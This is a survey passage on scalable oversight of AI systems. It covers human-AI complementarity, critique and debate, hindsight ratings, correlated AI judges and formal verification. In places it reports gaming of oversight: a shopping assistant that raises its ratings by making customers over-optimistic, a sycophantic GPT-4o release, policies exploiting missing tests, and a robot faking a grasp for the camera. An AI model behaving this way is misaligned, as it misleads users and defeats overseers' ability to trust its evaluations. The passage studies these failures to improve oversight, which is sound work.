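A person and an AI system can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI mistakes on 3,957 tasks, including spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the tasks and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the tasks the committee was right and the model wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0%.

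The researchers tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even with the best selection rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

People corrected fewer of a model's errors when the model had helped them. Unaided committees correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Committees that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, correctly answered only 20.6% of those questions, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. In another version, Gemini divided each task into parts and filled in most of them. Overall accuracy rose by two points, but the share of Gemini's errors that people corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

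Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They also chose tasks that models find hard, so the models' mistakes matter more than they would in easier work. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found similar behaviour in people who saw a model's suggestions on difficult questions. They adopted wrong suggestions 61% of the time.

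Mistakes that raters copy from a suggestion are worse for a reward model than ordinary ones. Raters who accept the same wrong suggestion all err in the same direction, so assistance can turn random errors into systematic ones even while average accuracy rises.

People can also give an AI system's opinion too much weight because it rests on evidence they have already seen. Suppose a rater and an AI assistant both read the first 300 lines of the 5,000-line log, and each is 70% confident that the agent behaved honestly. A rater who treats these as independent opinions will become

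0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

confident, although the assistant has added nothing. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses this mistake and shows that a more capable AI system can make the team less accurate.

The benefits of AI assistance can outweigh the harm from over-reliance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who never responded. People with an AI assistant generally did better than people or the AI alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Reviewers can presumably check many of these requirements against the case file, which makes a wrong recommendation easier to catch than a wrong opinion about whether an agent is being deceptive.

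### Critiques and debates

An AI critic can point to a specific flaw for the rater to check. For example, it might cite line 3,812 of a log, so the rater can read that line in a few seconds instead of searching for three hours. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. Both methods help raters who can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out but would not have found it on their own. They help less if the rater can't tell whether the criticism is correct.

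*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic helps weaker AI models judge a stronger model's answers about programs and logic puzzles. The judge read each answer and the stronger model's defence of it, with or without the critic's comments. In three of five pairings of models, the critic made the judge significantly more accurate and cut its false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judges tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

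Human judges have also done better after debates, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific topic, before and after seeing a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

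Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debates had only made people doubt their first answer and guess. The percentages imply about 92 participants, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that what people learned carried over to related questions, but the improvement on those questions was not statistically significant. With AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and seemed to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4.

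### Ratings given after the outcome

Even with help, a rater can't know what will happen after the rating. A customer who rates a shopping assistant before their new television arrives is judging it on how they expect the purchase to turn out, so the assistant can improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting ratings in hindsight. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can expose people to harm, so they have a model simulate the outcome and show it to the rater before the rating. The simulator doesn't receive the assistant's claims, so exaggerating them can't improve the simulated outcome.

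In the main test, a customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chooses among three products whose features only the assistant can see. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a product that does meet it, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $400 gives 0.8.

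The researchers trained one version of the assistant on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. An AI model simulated the customer during training. Two hundred people then tried the trained assistants.

| Result with human customers | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
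| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers were almost equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought. Immediate ratings alone would not have shown the difference, much as OpenAI's comparison test did not prevent the release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Hindsight reveals only the consequences that someone observes or simulates. In the human study, participants learned whether a product met their requirement only if they bought it. They would therefore not mark down an assistant for wrongly talking them out of a good purchase.

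The simulation also has to be accurate. In the shop, the product's features determine whether it meets the requirement. For advice to the tenant with unpaid rent, a simulator would have to predict what the landlord and a court would do, and if it reproduced the raters' errors about tenancy law, its predictions would seem to confirm those errors. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. Raters can also misjudge an outcome they have experienced, like the theme-park visitors who forget the hours they spent in line.

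### AI labels and written principles

An AI judge can read all of a 5,000-line log without getting tired. Developers can train it on human ratings or give it written instructions. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, a model uses them to compare answers, and a reward model learns from those comparisons. A principle such as "don't conceal failures" lets people express a value without finding every concealed failure themselves. But someone still has to think of the principle, and the judge has to recognise a concealed failure.

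The scores then inherit the limits of the judge and of whoever wrote its instructions or training labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, provide an example that at first seems to go beyond human raters. They trained small language models, one with only 125 million parameters, on 30% of a set of human comparisons and had them label the rest. When they trained larger models on these labels, they gave each label the weight

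C = 2 × (σ(d) − 0.5),

where d is the difference between the small model's scores for the two answers. A difference of 0.85 gives a weight of 0.4, and a tie gives 0. On average, the larger models scored about three points higher than models trained on human labels for the same comparisons (69.1% against 65.8%).

The small models can produce this result without any information that people lack. They matched the human labels only 63 to 69% of the time, but fitting a model to thousands of votes averages out many of the raters' random errors, and the weights reduce the influence of close comparisons. Mistakes that raters share would remain. They might gain influence, because the small model is likely to be most confident where raters were consistent.

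The test also limits what the result shows. A separate reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of its own starting version. The starting versions had learned from different labels, so the scores don't directly compare the trained models with each other. No person judged the answers in this comparison.

An AI judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, since guessing picks the better of two answers half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' explanations with human critiques of the same answers. Typically, 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed explanation. Rewarding judges for matching the critiques' main points as well as the verdict made their verdicts more accurate.

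Written critiques give a model more to learn from than a bare choice, because they show which difference the rater noticed. But Wang and colleagues count an explanation as sound if it resembles the human one. A judge that found a real flaw people missed could be marked wrong, and training would discourage it from mentioning such flaws.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers can ask several AI judges and take the majority verdict, but this helps only as far as the judges err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how many independent votes a panel of nine was worth. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, k judges are worth about

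k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.5. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

More capable models may not solve this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 language models. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is

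(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Among the 130 models, the more capable ones were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the two models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the test was 41% and 51%.

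These models are now old, but Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Errors correlated at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and at 0.41 for pairs of people and models. Human ratings can therefore add information to a panel of AI judges even when people are less accurate. AI reviews of scientific papers also overlap with one another much more than human reviews do, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026).

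When AI judges all disagree with a human label, the label may be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge had confidently contradicted the reference label. The median verdict of three other AI judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, matched the first judge's answer in 82 of them. The four judges may share blind spots, or some of the labels may be wrong. An independent check of the 82 cases could show which explanation is right, but more votes from similar judges could not.

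The scaling study of AI judges by Raychev and colleagues shows how such dependence can affect a whole experiment. Their gold model learned from votes on Reddit stories, smaller judges learned from the gold model, and policies learned from the smaller judges. All of these models, and the extra judge the researchers added as a check, belong to the Qwen3 family. A policy could therefore have scored well partly by matching preferences that Qwen3 models share.

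In one setting, when the policy's rating was at its highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line. An AI judge that compares two stories at a time has the same perceptual limit as a person doing so, because neither sees that hundreds of other stories start the same way. Showing the judge a large sample of the policy's stories would expose the repetition.

### Proof checkers, tests and sensors

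Measurement can take judgment out of the scoring altogether. Yang and colleagues arrange training methods on a ladder from L0 to L4 according to how much work people still do during training:

- **L0:** People judge individual outputs.
- **L1:** People's judgments or criteria go into a reusable evaluator, such as a reward model.
- **L2:** Rewards no longer depend on human evaluation. They may come from the results of running a program or from the model's own confidence.
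- **L3:** The system also produces its own tasks or environments.
- **L4:** Policy, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together, which remains an ideal.

A higher level involves less human work, but its reward isn't necessarily more reliable. A model's confidence and a proof checker can both supply rewards without human ratings, but the model may be confidently wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

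A proof checker provides unusually strong evidence because it verifies that every step follows from the previous ones. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they couldn't verify all the computer calculations. Hales and his collaborators rewrote the proof in a formal language, and by 2014 proof-checking software had verified it. The same kind of software can score a proof written by an AI system, however long it is. By contrast, the specialists in *IMProofBench* often disagreed about whether a solution's logic was faulty.

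People still have to choose the statement to be proved. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes" in the formal version. The checker will correctly accept a trivial proof of the wrong claim. Checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands both the formal language and the original question.

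Tests of computer programs leave more room for error because they check only some inputs. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, two random tests have a 2% chance of finding it, and 34 have a 29% chance. It takes about 300 tests to find it with 95% probability. Elasky and colleagues used a version of a programming benchmark with additional tests because the original accepted more wrong programs. Training on test results rewards a policy for exploiting missing tests, just as training on ratings rewards it for exploiting what raters miss.

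Instruments can measure things that people can't sense. A pressure sensor in the robot's fingers would have distinguished a real grasp from a hand held in front of the camera. But a reward for pressure alone could teach the robot to crush the object, so someone has to decide what else to measure and for how long. In the tenant's case, a developer could measure whether people who followed the advice kept their homes. That would take months, and the result would also depend on landlords, courts and the tenants' finances.

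Some qualities cannot be measured with an instrument. Whether a message comforts a grieving friend, for example, depends on how people receive it, and raters remain the most direct source of information about that. Jain and colleagues argue that human input will stay necessary for this reason, even if AI systems become better at checking facts.

The table sets out which limit each remedy moves and which it leaves in place.

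| Remedy | Limit moved | Limit left | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | Lack of time to find facts | Interpreting the evidence | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, with no significant change where it was wrong (Jain and colleagues) |
| AI answers shown to raters | Lack of time or skill, where the AI is right | The AI's mistakes, which raters copy | Committees corrected 20.6% of the AI's errors instead of 36.7% (Shi and colleagues) |
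| Critiques and debate | Difficulty of finding a flaw | Claims the rater can't check | Fewer wrong answers accepted in three of five pairings of AI models (Elasky and colleagues); uncertain gains for people (Carro and colleagues) |
| Hindsight ratings | Consequences hidden at the time of rating | Outcomes that nobody observes or simulates correctly | True utility of 0.43 instead of −0.16 (Liang and colleagues) |
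| AI judges and written principles | Lack of time and attention; random errors | Errors that judges share with each other or with the people who trained them | Nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*); gains from confident AI labels, scored by another reward model (Afzali and colleagues) |
| Proof checkers, tests and sensors | Human perception and judgment of each output | Choice of statement, test or measure | Software verified a proof that twelve referees could not fully check |
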